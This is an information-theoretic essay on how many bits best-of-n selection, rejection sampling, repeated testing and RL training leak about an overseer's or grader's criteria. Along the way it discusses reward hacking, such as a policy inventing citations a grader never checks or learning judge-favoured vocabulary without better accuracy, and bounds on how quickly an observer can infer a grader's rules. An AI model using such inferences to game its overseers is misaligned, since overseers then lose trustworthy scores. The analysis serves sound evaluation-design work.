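# How much selection, filtering and repeated evaluation reveal about an overseer's criteria

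## What selection and repeated testing can give away

Developers of AI systems usually judge what a model produces rather than writing down in full what they want from it. A person or a program compares several answers and keeps the best, rejects answers that fail a check, or scores each new version of the model on the same test. Each judgement follows some rule, and anyone who sees enough judgements can begin to work the rule out. Information theory offers a way to measure in bits how much they can work out. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Whether this information does any harm depends a good deal on how sound the rule is.

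The *overseer* is whoever or whatever judges the outputs, such as a person, a test suite, a monitor, or a reward model (a model that has learned to score outputs). Its *criteria* are the rule it uses to score, accept or reject them. The *policy* is the model being judged, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The *reference policy* is that distribution before any selection or training against the overseer.

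### A grader that likes citations

Suppose a grader receives 16 of a policy's answers to each question and keeps one, a method called best-of-n (here, n = 16). A quarter of the policy's answers cite a source. The grader prefers answers with citations, without disclosing this, and picks at random among them. All 16 answers lack a citation for only about 1% of questions, so 99% of the answers it keeps cite a source. If the grader didn't care about citations, 25% would.

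One winning answer with a citation is mild evidence that the grader prefers citations, because it is about four times as likely if the grader has that preference as if it is indifferent. Five in a row raise the ratio to nearly a thousand to one, even though the observer has seen no rejected answers and heard no reasons. The observer does need to know that 25% of the policy's answers have citations. If they all did, every winner would have one whatever the grader preferred.

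The same comparison works for any hidden score. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) compares winners with independent draws from the reference policy. It proves that, given unlimited data, the ratio between how often an output wins and how often the policy produces it ranks outputs exactly as the hidden score does. Only this ranking can be learned from winners, because picking the highest-scoring output depends only on the order of the scores.

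Real graders have weaker and odder preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the diversity of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same advantage in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. When four language models judged the same pairs, diversity had a larger effect (5.2 to 7.5 points), but the effect of citation number varied by model. One penalised citation-heavy answers by 12.8 points, and two showed no significant effect.

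If a judge's preference turns an even contest into 53.5 against 46.5, an observer would need roughly 280 comparisons, on average, before the evidence doubled the odds that the preference exists. But the observer may eventually understand the preference better than the judge does, since Hou and colleagues point out that even the judges may not know why they preferred one answer to another.

### What the observer gets to see

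An overseer that releases only the winners reveals about as little as it can while still delivering something. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, but it can reveal the overseer's absolute standard, which winners can't, because the best of 16 bad answers is still a winner. An overseer that draws outputs until one passes, then keeps it, is doing rejection sampling. Many papers use that name for best-of-n, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, so readers have to check which procedure a paper means. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) combines choosing a winner with pass-or-fail verdicts by letting labellers reject every candidate. Its reward model can then estimate a threshold of acceptability for each prompt, which will be higher for a factual question than for a creative one.

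An observer who sees the losers beside the winner doesn't need to get the 25% from another source. Such pairs also make it easier to put the criteria into words. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model reads pairs of chosen and rejected answers and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then merges similar principles and keeps those that test well, with the aim of letting a second reader reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) defines a candidate principle's coverage as the share of comparisons to which it applies, and its accuracy as the share of those it gets right. For example, "Prefer the answer that cites a source" would cover only the pairs in which exactly one answer cites a source.

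A set of choices can reveal the rule behind it even when no single choice does. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a method for selecting preference pairs by how well they agree with a hidden instruction, though the selected pairs look unrelated to it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used this method to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, with instructions such as one to be extremely sycophantic. They then searched for a written prompt that would account for the selection. For almost all of the five models they tried, at least one of three searches produced a prompt that clearly described the hidden trait. Searches on random subsets of the same data nearly always produced generic prompts. The recovery is rough, and one of the sycophancy prompts includes an unrelated warning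 about carbs.

Scores can carry more information than pass/fail results. On a test of 1,000 questions, an announcement that a model passed carries at most one bit. The number of correct answers has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry just under ten bits. A list of which answers were right can carry up to 1,000 bits, and it also shows where the model went wrong.

What selection, filtering and evaluation reveal adds up over repeated rounds. The *transcript* is everything the overseer has told the party it judges so far. Even 20 pass-or-fail verdicts allow about a million different transcripts. An attempt is *adaptive* if someone chose it based on earlier results. Adaptive attempts let the judged party use each new verdict to test whatever is still in doubt.

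### Who can learn from it

Training a policy on the outputs a grader selected changes its weights, so if the grader favours citations, the policy can learn to include them. An agent can also learn with its weights fixed, by reading feedback in its context or by carrying notes from one task to the next. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that identified defects. An automated revision of its prompt picked up the vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

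Developers also learn from a test, even when they don't intend to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists the ordinary ways this happens: tuning a model's settings, choosing its input features, deciding when to stop training, and any decision an analyst makes after looking at a result. The test shapes the resulting model through these decisions, even if the model was never trained on it.

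A frozen model learns nothing when someone filters its outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that best-of-n does not change the underlying model. After a year of filtering with the citation grader, the model will still cite a source a quarter of the time. But the filtered outputs carry the grader's preference to anyone who collects them, including whoever trains the next model on them.

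However, data can carry information without passing it on to a model trained on it. Hu and colleagues also studied number sequences written by a model that was instructed to love a particular animal. Training two Llama models on such sequences barely changed their stated preferences, yet a search through the same data recovered prompts that named the animal.

### Four measures, with coins

*Entropy* is average uncertainty about an outcome. For outcomes with probabilities p, it equals the sum of −p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. A coin with heads on both sides has zero entropy, because nobody learns anything from a result they were sure of. Nautilus' *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* (2022) introduces the subject with this example. Papers that use natural logarithms give results in nats,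 and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution has moved from another. If selection turns a reference distribution p into a new distribution q, then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log₂(q / p).

If you flip a fair coin twice and keep a head whenever either flip gives one, the kept result is heads 75% of the time, and its divergence from the fair coin is 0.19 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) work through this case in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and find that the divergence grows with more flips but never exceeds one bit, although the formula that earlier papers used for best-of-n grows without limit. The limit is one bit because half of the fair coin's outputs were already heads.

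*Mutual information* is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy before looking minus the entropy that remains afterwards, which is called the conditional entropy. McGill University's course chapter *Information Theory* explains conditional entropy as the number of bits needed to send a message about one variable when sender and receiver have both already seen the other.

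Suppose a bag holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and somebody draws one at random and flips it once. Before the flip, there is one bit of uncertainty about which coin was drawn. Tails, which happens a quarter of the time, shows that the coin is fair. Heads makes the odds two to one in favor of the two-headed coin, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty after the flip is 0.69 bits, so the flip provides 0.31 bits of information on average.

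The citation grader poses the same problem with different numbers. An observer who initially considers it equally likely that the grader prefers citations or is indifferent to them gains an average of 0.51 bits from seeing whether the first winner has a citation.

### Movement, information and harm

People easily confuse three quantities: how far selection moves the outputs, how much it reveals about the criteria, and how much damage someone could do with what it reveals.

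The citation grader shifts the outputs by 1.9 bits of KL divergence on every question. The first winner gives an observer about half a bit of information about the grader's preference, and later winners give less and less. The total can't exceed one bit, because the observer was unsure about only one yes-or-no question. An observer who already knew the preference learns nothing about it from the winners, even though the outputs shift just as much. Conversely, a developer who reads a test score and leaves the model unchanged gains information without shifting the outputs.

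The *proxy reward* is the score that the overseer can compute, and the *true reward* is the quality that the score is meant to stand for. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Learning the same number of bits about a grader's taste can improve a policy or lead to harmful reward hacking. Suppose a policy discovers that the grader prefers answers with citations. If those answers really are better, the policy will improve, but if the grader never opens the sources, the policy can invent them.

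So a small amount of information can still have a large effect. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate that choosing one of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits about the answer checker, provided the runs themselves used no information about it. They add that this doesn't limit the gain in performance, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. They are concerned with gains, but the same reasoning applies to losses.

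An inaccurate score also doesn't guarantee that selection will make outputs worse. Wahi considers a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy scores every output wrongly but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting harder on it can't systematically make the outputs worse.

### Learning the items or learning the rule

A team that keeps scoring its models on the same 1,000 questions may learn that the answer key is wrong on question 412. It may also learn that the questions all have four options and that models do better after practice with that format. Knowing about question 412 helps only on this test, but practice with the format helps on any test of the same kind.

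*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes two ways in which training data can spoil a test. Test-data contamination means that the training data included the test items or near copies of them, while task contamination means that it included examples of the same task. A model trained on three school maths problems may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one trained on 10,000 may complete the next by following a learned pattern.

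Task knowledge can have a large effect on scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With equal pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same practice on similar tasks, the gaps shrank to half a point.

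Memorised questions probably don't explain the newer models' advantage on MMLU. On two other tests, the newer models had no advantage in the original format but gained one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice". Some developers had chosen their training data partly by how it affected benchmark scores, which is a way of learning the task through repeated testing.

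Developers keep a *holdout set* of test items out of training to measure performance on new cases. When they reuse it, knowledge of its particular items raises the score above performance on fresh cases, and the difference is called *score inflation*. Knowledge of the task may produce no inflation, because it helps just as much on fresh questions of the same kind. With the citation grader, knowing the general rule that citations win matters more than remembering which answer won on one question, because the rule helps with every question the grader judges.

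Overseers want a policy to learn some of their criteria. Developers collect preferences because they can't spell out good behaviour in advance, and a policy that learned nothing about the criteria couldn't improve by them. But the same choices can also teach the policy things its developers don't want it to learn. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's votes between AI systems that search the web, found that its users, unlike the researchers judging scientific answers, favoured responses with more citations. In the statistical model of those votes, citations that supported the claim beside them had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. A policy trained on such votes can learn to cite its sources, which its developers presumably want, but it can learn just as easily that the sources needn't be relevant.

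## How many bits one selection can reveal

The citation grader keeps one answer in 16, and its first winner gives an observer about half a bit. That figure depends on the observer having a single suspicion to check. An overseer rarely knows what its observers suspect, so a limit that holds for any criteria is more useful. Best-of-n has such a limit, which depends only on n and is 2.65 bits per winner at n = 16. It holds because choosing the best of n can move the outputs only a limited distance from the reference policy, and a winner can't reveal more about the criteria, on average, than the distance the outputs have moved.

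### How far the best of n can move the outputs

Each output the policy might give to a prompt has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's outputs that the overseer scores lower. An output with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the policy produces. We assume for now that no two outputs have the same score and that the policy has so many possible outputs that each one is very unlikely. The rank of a single draw from the policy is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

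The winner's rank is the largest of n such draws. It falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the winner's density, n·uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 16 the density is 16 at the top and about 0.0005 at the median, so selection makes the very best outputs 16 times as common as they were and median ones about 2,000 times rarer.

An ordinary draw has a density of 1 everywhere, so the KL divergence between winners and ordinary draws is

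KL = ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u for the winner).

The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, which leaves

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For n = 16 that is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the same density for outputs instead of ranks: selection multiplies an output's probability by n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of the policy's outputs that score no higher. An output can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so the multiplier never exceeds n and the divergence never exceeds ln n. The subtracted term arises because most winners rank a little below the top, and it approaches one nat (1.44 bits) as n grows.

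### An upper bound that passed for an equality

Beirami and colleagues prove that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Researchers had used it as the exact value for years, and the paper lists six earlier papers that did so. The calculation above is exact for ranks, but selection returns an output. If a policy has few possible outputs, each one covers an interval of ranks as wide as its probability, and we can't tell from the output where in that interval the draw fell. Removing the same information from two distributions can't increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between outputs is at most the divergence between ranks.

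The fair coin with heads preferred shows how far off the formula can be. Tails fill the ranks from 0 to 0.5 and heads fill the rest. Tails survive the selection only if all n flips come up tails, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, and the true divergence works out at

KL = ln 2 − h(1/2ⁿ),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. Entropy can't be negative, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, which is one bit. With 16 flips the coin has practically reached that limit, while the formula gives 2.65 bits. With 1,000 flips the formula gives 8.5, and the coin is still at one.

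Something similar happens with any finite set of outputs. As n grows, best-of-n ends up producing only the top-scoring output, and the divergence levels off at log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is that output's probability under the reference policy. The rise can be uneven. Beirami and colleagues constructed an example in which a policy has five outputs and the best has a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence settles near two bits while the selection is in effect choosing among the four common outputs. It climbs towards 13.3 bits only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to turn up.

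The formula's accuracy depends on how often draws from the policy repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that it overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws match. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the overshoot in nats is at most four times the expected number of matching pairs. If the probability of a match is one in a million, the formula for n = 16 is off by less than 0.0005 nats. According to Beirami and colleagues, the derivation of the formula that Hilton and Gao published in 2022 implicitly assumed that repeats are rare.

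Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so the formula is probably close to the truth for essays or programs, provided the scores have few ties. It can be less accurate for short factual answers, which repeat more often. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, a Google language model, on a few hand-picked prompts. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at around 20 draws. Suppose one wording makes up 90% of the policy's answers and also scores highest. Choosing the best of 20 then moves the outputs by about 0.15 bits, but the formula gives 2.95.

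The mistake was fairly harmless for the formula's original purpose. Researchers mostly used the formula to plot how much reward best-of-n gained for a given divergence, and overstating the divergence made best-of-n look slightly worse than it was. For an overseer worried about leaks, an overestimate is also safer than an underestimate.

The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes a finite number of outputs, all with different scores. The citation grader breaks the second assumption because it has only two scores, with ties broken at random. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a different proof that allows ties and infinitely many outputs, as long as winners with a given score are distributed like ordinary outputs with that score. Random tie-breaking ensures this. The proof compares the longest of n random, exponentially distributed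 waiting times with a single one, and the divergence between those two is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Converting waiting times to scores and then scores to outputs can't increase the divergence, so this is also the limit for the outputs. They reach it if the scores are continuous and no two outputs share one. The citation grader moves the outputs by 1.9 bits out of a possible 2.65, because its score depends only on whether an answer cites a source.

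Mroueh bounds several other measures of distance in the same way. One of them, total variation, determines how well anyone can tell a winner from an ordinary draw. For n = 16 it is at most 0.78. So if you see one output that is equally likely to be a winner or an ordinary draw, you will guess correctly which it is at most 89% of the time, even if you know the criteria perfectly.

### From movement to information about the criteria

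All of this concerns how far the outputs move. The link to information runs through what the observer expected to see.

Call the criteria C, and suppose the observer has some idea of what they might be and how likely each possibility is. Each possible rule c would produce its own distribution of winners, q_c. Averaging these distributions, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each rule is, gives q̄, the observer's forecast of the winner. Mutual information is the average divergence of the q_c from that forecast. With p as the reference policy, the following identity always holds:

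average KL(q_c ‖ p) = I(C; winner) + KL(q̄ ‖ p).

The last term can't be negative, so the information about the criteria is at most the average divergence from the reference policy. The average divergence of the possible selected policies is smallest when measured from their average, q̄, so measuring from p can't give a smaller number.

In the citation grader example, the observer thinks the grader is equally likely to prefer citations, which would move the outputs 1.90 bits from the reference policy, or to be indifferent to them, which would not move the outputs at all. The average shift is 0.95 bits. The observer forecasts a 62% chance that the winner cites a source, and this forecast is itself 0.44 bits from the reference policy. Subtracting this from the average shift leaves 0.51 bits, which is how much the winner reveals about the grader's preference.

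Those 0.44 bits measure movement in the outputs that the observer already expected. Real overseers probably produce a lot of this expected movement. Nearly every plausible grader prefers fluent answers to garbled ones, so selecting fluent answers moves the outputs without revealing anything about the grader's criteria.

In other cases the bound is exact. Suppose an overseer flips a fair coin twice and keeps the side it prefers if either flip shows it, and the observer has no idea which side that is. The preferred side comes up 75% of the time, but the observer still forecasts an even chance of heads or tails, the same as for the reference coin. The observer couldn't predict any of the shift from 50% to 75%, so the kept result reveals the full 0.19 bits that the bound allows.

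*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) credits the inequality to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov. Researchers in reinforcement learning have used it for a similar problem, in which an agent knows a goal and its actions may reveal it. *InfoBot* (2019) proves that the information between goal and action is at most the average KL divergence between the agent's policy and a default policy that doesn't depend on the goal. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) derives the corresponding bound for the situation the agent is in. Replacing "goal" with "criteria" and "action" with "winner" gives the result for selection. This substitution and its combination with the formula for best-of-n follow directly from the published results, but are not published theorems themselves. They leave little room for error, since the formula holds for every possible rule and therefore for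 the average over rules.

The cap applies to the total information revealed only if the reference policy does not depend on the unknown criteria. If developers have already trained the policy with the same grader, its ordinary outputs also reveal information about the criteria, and the cap covers only what the new selection adds.

### When the observer also sees the losers

An observer who sees all n candidates and knows which one won can learn more, up to log₂ n bits. The policy generates the candidates independently of the criteria, so the candidates alone reveal nothing about the criteria. Given the candidates, the only new information is which one won, and an answer with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits.

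Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a closely related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their setup, an AI system doesn't know a designer's true reward, and the designer describes it in a message of k bits. Whatever the system infers from the message has at most k bits of mutual information with the true reward. The paper is concerned with conveying too little information, and argues that a designer would need an impractical number of bits to make some objectives safe. The same bound applies to an overseer that wants to reveal little.

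| Candidates (n) | Winner alone, at most | Winner and losers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 4 bits |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 10 bits |

Hiding the losers therefore lowers the cap by 0.7 bits for a pair and by at most 1.44 bits for any n. That is a 72% reduction for a pair and a 14% reduction for a thousand candidates. The caps grow slowly with n, since going from 100 candidates to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation and adds 3.3 bits.

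Publishing a full ranking of sixteen candidates can reveal up to about 44 bits, because they have about 21 trillion possible orders. This is eleven times the cap for naming only the winner.

The counting argument still holds if an observer picks the candidates deliberately instead of at random, as long as the choice depends only on what the observer already knows. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes the standard way to do this when learning a reward function, which is to choose each pair to maximize the mutual information between the answer and the reward function's parameters. With a consistent judge, the answer reveals a full bit if the observer considered both outcomes equally likely, which is the ideal case, and nothing if the observer could already predict it.

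### Why a low cap says more than a high one

These bounds are upper limits on what a selection can reveal. If the limit is 2.65 bits, an observer who needs 20 bits can't get them from one winner, and any particular winner may reveal less than 2.65 bits or nothing.

One selection can reveal hundreds of times less than the cap. Suppose a judge leans 53.5 to 46.5 either towards some feature or against it, and an observer doesn't know which. The cap for a choice between two visible candidates is one bit, but one choice from this judge reveals about 0.0035 bits. The outcome depends mostly on things other than the feature, such as other qualities of the answers or the judge's mood, and the cap doesn't account for these. An overseer that deliberately adds noise to its choices also shifts the outputs less. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) and *Universal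 Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derive bounds for this case that depend on the amount of noise.

The caps also apply only to averages, so a lucky observer can learn more than the average, or even more than the cap, from one outcome. With the citation grader, a winner that cites a source removes 0.27 bits of uncertainty, because the observer partly expected it. A winner without a citation removes 0.90 bits, because it almost rules out the preference. An overseer who needs a guarantee for every outcome would need a stronger kind of bound.

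We also can't tell from the numbers which bits have leaked. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* reports a similar objection by Wilde and colleagues, who found that reducing uncertainty about all of a reward function's parameters may be the wrong aim if the learner needs something else. An observer might learn several bits about how a grader ranks bad answers and still not know how it treats good ones. The effect on the true reward is a separate question from how many bits leaked and which ones.

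### Rejection sampling

If a share p of the reference policy's outputs pass the overseer's test, rejection sampling draws from the passing outputs, each with its original probability multiplied by 1/p. Because this ratio is the same for every passing output, the KL divergence from the reference policy is log₂(1/p) bits. Beirami and colleagues prove this under the name "rewind-and-repeat". Unlike the formula for best-of-n, this value is exact, whether the policy has few outputs or many.

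The same identity implies that an accepted output reveals at most log₂(1/p) bits about the criteria, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, the limit is 6.6 bits. If the observer is unsure how strict the test is, the limit is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible pass rates.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) derives the same quantity from the searcher's side. It models a decision as drawing points until one falls in a target set. The number of bits needed to specify the choice grows with the logarithm of the expected number of draws. At a pass rate of 1%, the overseer expects to draw 100 outputs to get one that passes, which corresponds to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

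An observer who sees every output and its verdict can learn more. The outputs alone again reveal nothing, so all the information is in the number of draws until the first pass. The first pass comes on draw k with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹·p. Beirami and colleagues give this geometric distribution, and it follows directly that its entropy is h(p)/p bits. This caps what the observer can learn, because each verdict carries at most h(p) bits and there are 1/p verdicts on average. If the pass rate is unknown, the cap still holds with 1/p as the average number of draws, because the geometric distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over the positive whole numbers with the same average.

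| Pass rate (p) | Average number of draws | Accepted output alone, at most | Whole run of verdicts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 bits | 4.7 bits |
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 bits | 8.1 bits |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 11.4 bits |

A long list of rejections reveals little when rejection is the normal result. At a 1% acceptance rate, each rejection carries 0.0145 bits. A run that ends with the first acceptance has 99 rejections on average, which together carry 1.4 bits, and the acceptance carries another 6.6.

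Two invented cases show when an observer learns the full 8.1 bits. In the first, the policy produces 100 code words equally often and the overseer accepts only one of them, its secret. The accepted word reveals the secret completely, which is worth log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, so the earlier rejections add nothing to the total. In the second, the overseer has marked a random 1% of an enormous set of outputs as acceptable. Each verdict then gives new information about one more output, and the run reveals the full 8.1 bits, but the observer still can't predict the verdict on the next new output any better than before.

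An overseer that doesn't know its pass rate can still estimate the divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that if the first pass comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the divergence in nats on average. A pass on the fourth draw gives an estimate of 1.83 nats, or 2.6 bits. The estimate from a single run is rough, but averaging over prompts improves it.

By the overseer's own scores, the best of 16 draws beats a fresh draw from the policy up to 94% of the time (n/(n + 1) for the best of n). Rejection sampling matches this with a pass rate of about 12%. It needs only 8.5 draws on average instead of 16, but the cap for its accepted output is 3.1 bits, compared with 2.65 for best-of-16.

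### Many rounds

Information from successive rounds adds up by the chain rule, a standard identity of information theory. If T₁, T₂ and so on are what the observer sees in each round, then

I(C; T₁, …, T_k) = I(C; T₁) + I(C; T₂ | T₁) + … + I(C; T_k | T₁, …, T_k₋₁).

Each term is the information one round adds to what the earlier rounds revealed, and the caps for a single round apply to each term. A thousand rounds of best-of-16 can therefore reveal at most 2,650 bits if the observer sees only the winners, or 4,000 if the observer also sees the losers. The total also can't exceed the entropy of the criteria, which is the observer's uncertainty about them before the first round.

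Selections by the citation grader can reveal at most one bit in total, which is the entropy of the observer's initial uncertainty about the grader. The first winner provides 0.51 bits on average, the second adds 0.26 and the third 0.11. Adding up the divergences for three rounds would give a cap of 2.9 bits, and the entropy is the tighter limit from the second round onwards. For a reward model with billions of parameters, the observer's uncertainty is so large that the entropy limit hardly matters, and the sum over rounds is the only useful cap.

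The chain rule also gives the minimum number of rounds needed to identify the criteria. If the criteria are 20 yes-or-no preferences and the observer starts with no information about any of them, identifying them all takes 20 bits. An observer of best-of-16 therefore needs at least five rounds if the losers are visible and at least eight if they are hidden. In practice it would take far more, because hardly any comparison splits the remaining possibilities evenly.

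These caps also hold when attempts are adaptive. An observer who chooses the next 16 candidates after studying every earlier verdict still gets at most four bits from learning which one won. Adaptivity can bring the observer closer to the cap, because well-chosen candidates keep each answer hard to predict. If the observer sees only the winners, each round's divergence must be measured from the policy used in that round, and the observer must know that policy.

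The sum is only valid if it includes everything that varies with the criteria. If an overseer comments only when something displeases it, its silence is also informative. Marklund and colleagues consider a version of this case in which the length of the designer's message may depend on the true reward. The message can then convey slightly more information than its average length. For example, a message that averages 92 bits can convey about 100.

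The policy itself can also leak information about the criteria, which is easier to overlook. Suppose developers retrain the policy between rounds on scores that outsiders never see. The next round's candidates then depend on the criteria in a way that the visible transcript doesn't account for, so even an output that nobody selected can be informative. If training on the citation grader's scores has raised the share of answers with citations from 25% to 90%, a single unselected answer from the new model is evidence about the grader. The identity still caps this information, as long as the divergence is measured from the original policy, before any training against the overseer. For this model, the cap is 1.4 bits per answer, on top of whatever the visible selections reveal.

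## How much of it a trained policy takes in

Two common ways to train a policy on an overseer's verdicts are to fine-tune it on the winning outputs and to turn each score directly into a change in its weights. Neither passes on many bits about the overseer, but a few bits can be enough to identify the overseer if the policy starts with a short list of likely graders.

### Two routes into the weights

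To fine-tune on winners, developers train the policy to predict the outputs that the overseer chose, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The overseer's scores only determine which texts are in the training set, and the training calculation doesn't use them.

Policy-gradient training uses the scores themselves. The policy writes several answers to each problem, the overseer scores each one, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score to get that answer's *advantage*. If 4 of 16 answers pass, each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. For each answer, the program computes the weight change that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by the advantage, and adds up the results. If all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't change the weights.

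Fine-tuning a policy on its own outputs that passed a test starts, on average, in the same direction as policy-gradient training with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The two methods diverge later because fine-tuning usually reuses the same outputs several times, while policy-gradient training keeps sampling new ones from the updated policy.

### About one bit per episode

An *episode* is one attempt and its score. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that a policy gradient can absorb only about one bit per episode, however large the model is. Call the update G, the direction that would make the answer more likely S, the advantage A and the unknown reward function R. The direction depends only on the policy and the answer, so it reveals nothing new about R. Given the training so far,

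I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A).

The first step holds because the program computes G from S and A, and a calculation can't add information about R. If the advantage has B possible values, its entropy is at most log₂ B, which is one bit for pass or fail. Subtracting a group average creates more possible values, but 16 advantages computed from 16 pass-or-fail verdicts can't contain more than 16 bits in total.

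In one experiment, the lab trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, the run supplies at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The lab estimates that ordinary training text contains around one bit per token, so 320 written answers of 1,000 tokens each would contain as much information.

Real training runs supply less information than this ceiling allows, because a verdict carries a full bit only when half the answers pass. In a blog post on bits per sample, Dwarkesh Patel compares getting a verdict with being shown the right answer. A policy guessing blindly among 100,000 tokens would get 16.6 bits from seeing the right one, but only about 0.0002 bits from a verdict on its guess. The argument for the ceiling also applies only to policy gradients. Thinking Machines Lab notes that an algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings might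 get much more out of each episode.

The information a policy gets from training verdicts need not be about the overseer's general rule. In a maths run, the reward function includes the answer key, so the verdict on one problem may reveal only the answer to that problem. If a policy already encodes the grader's criteria, training adds almost no information about them, though it can still make correct answers more frequent.

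### How small the update can be

If so little information comes in, a small update should be able to hold it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The width of these thin matrices is the adapter's *rank*. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trained parameters, or 0.04% of the model's size. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on two sets of maths problems when each method used its best learning rate.

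This agrees with the bit count but hardly tests it. The lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate the adapter could store nearly 19 bits per episode, so we can't tell from the match whether the policy absorbed one bit per episode or ten.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the update far smaller in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method fixes a few random directions in which the weights can move and trains only the distance along each. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on written solutions reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and fine-tuning reached 84%.

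The run collected about 90,000 verdicts (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes), but training changed only 26 bytes of the model. The policy therefore can't have retained more than 208 bits from the run, whether about the grader or anything else.

The 15-point gain probably overstates what the policy learned about maths. In the paper's second set of experiments, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after 13 numbers were trained. Across six maths benchmarks in that set, training 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieved 87%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. Their results cover only maths, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models.

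Two other papers from 2026 also find that small updates are enough, at least for some models. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* reports that a rank-32 adapter with 0.27–0.49% of the base model's parameters could reproduce the accuracy of models already trained with reinforcement learning. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) got 79.3% on hard maths problems from a rank-1 adapter and 77.3% from full fine-tuning of the same Qwen model. That is effectively a tie, since repeated runs varied by much more than two points. At rank 128, accuracy fell to 4.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 4% with every adapter they tried. A policy may therefore fail to learn because of the training recipe rather than a lack of capacity.

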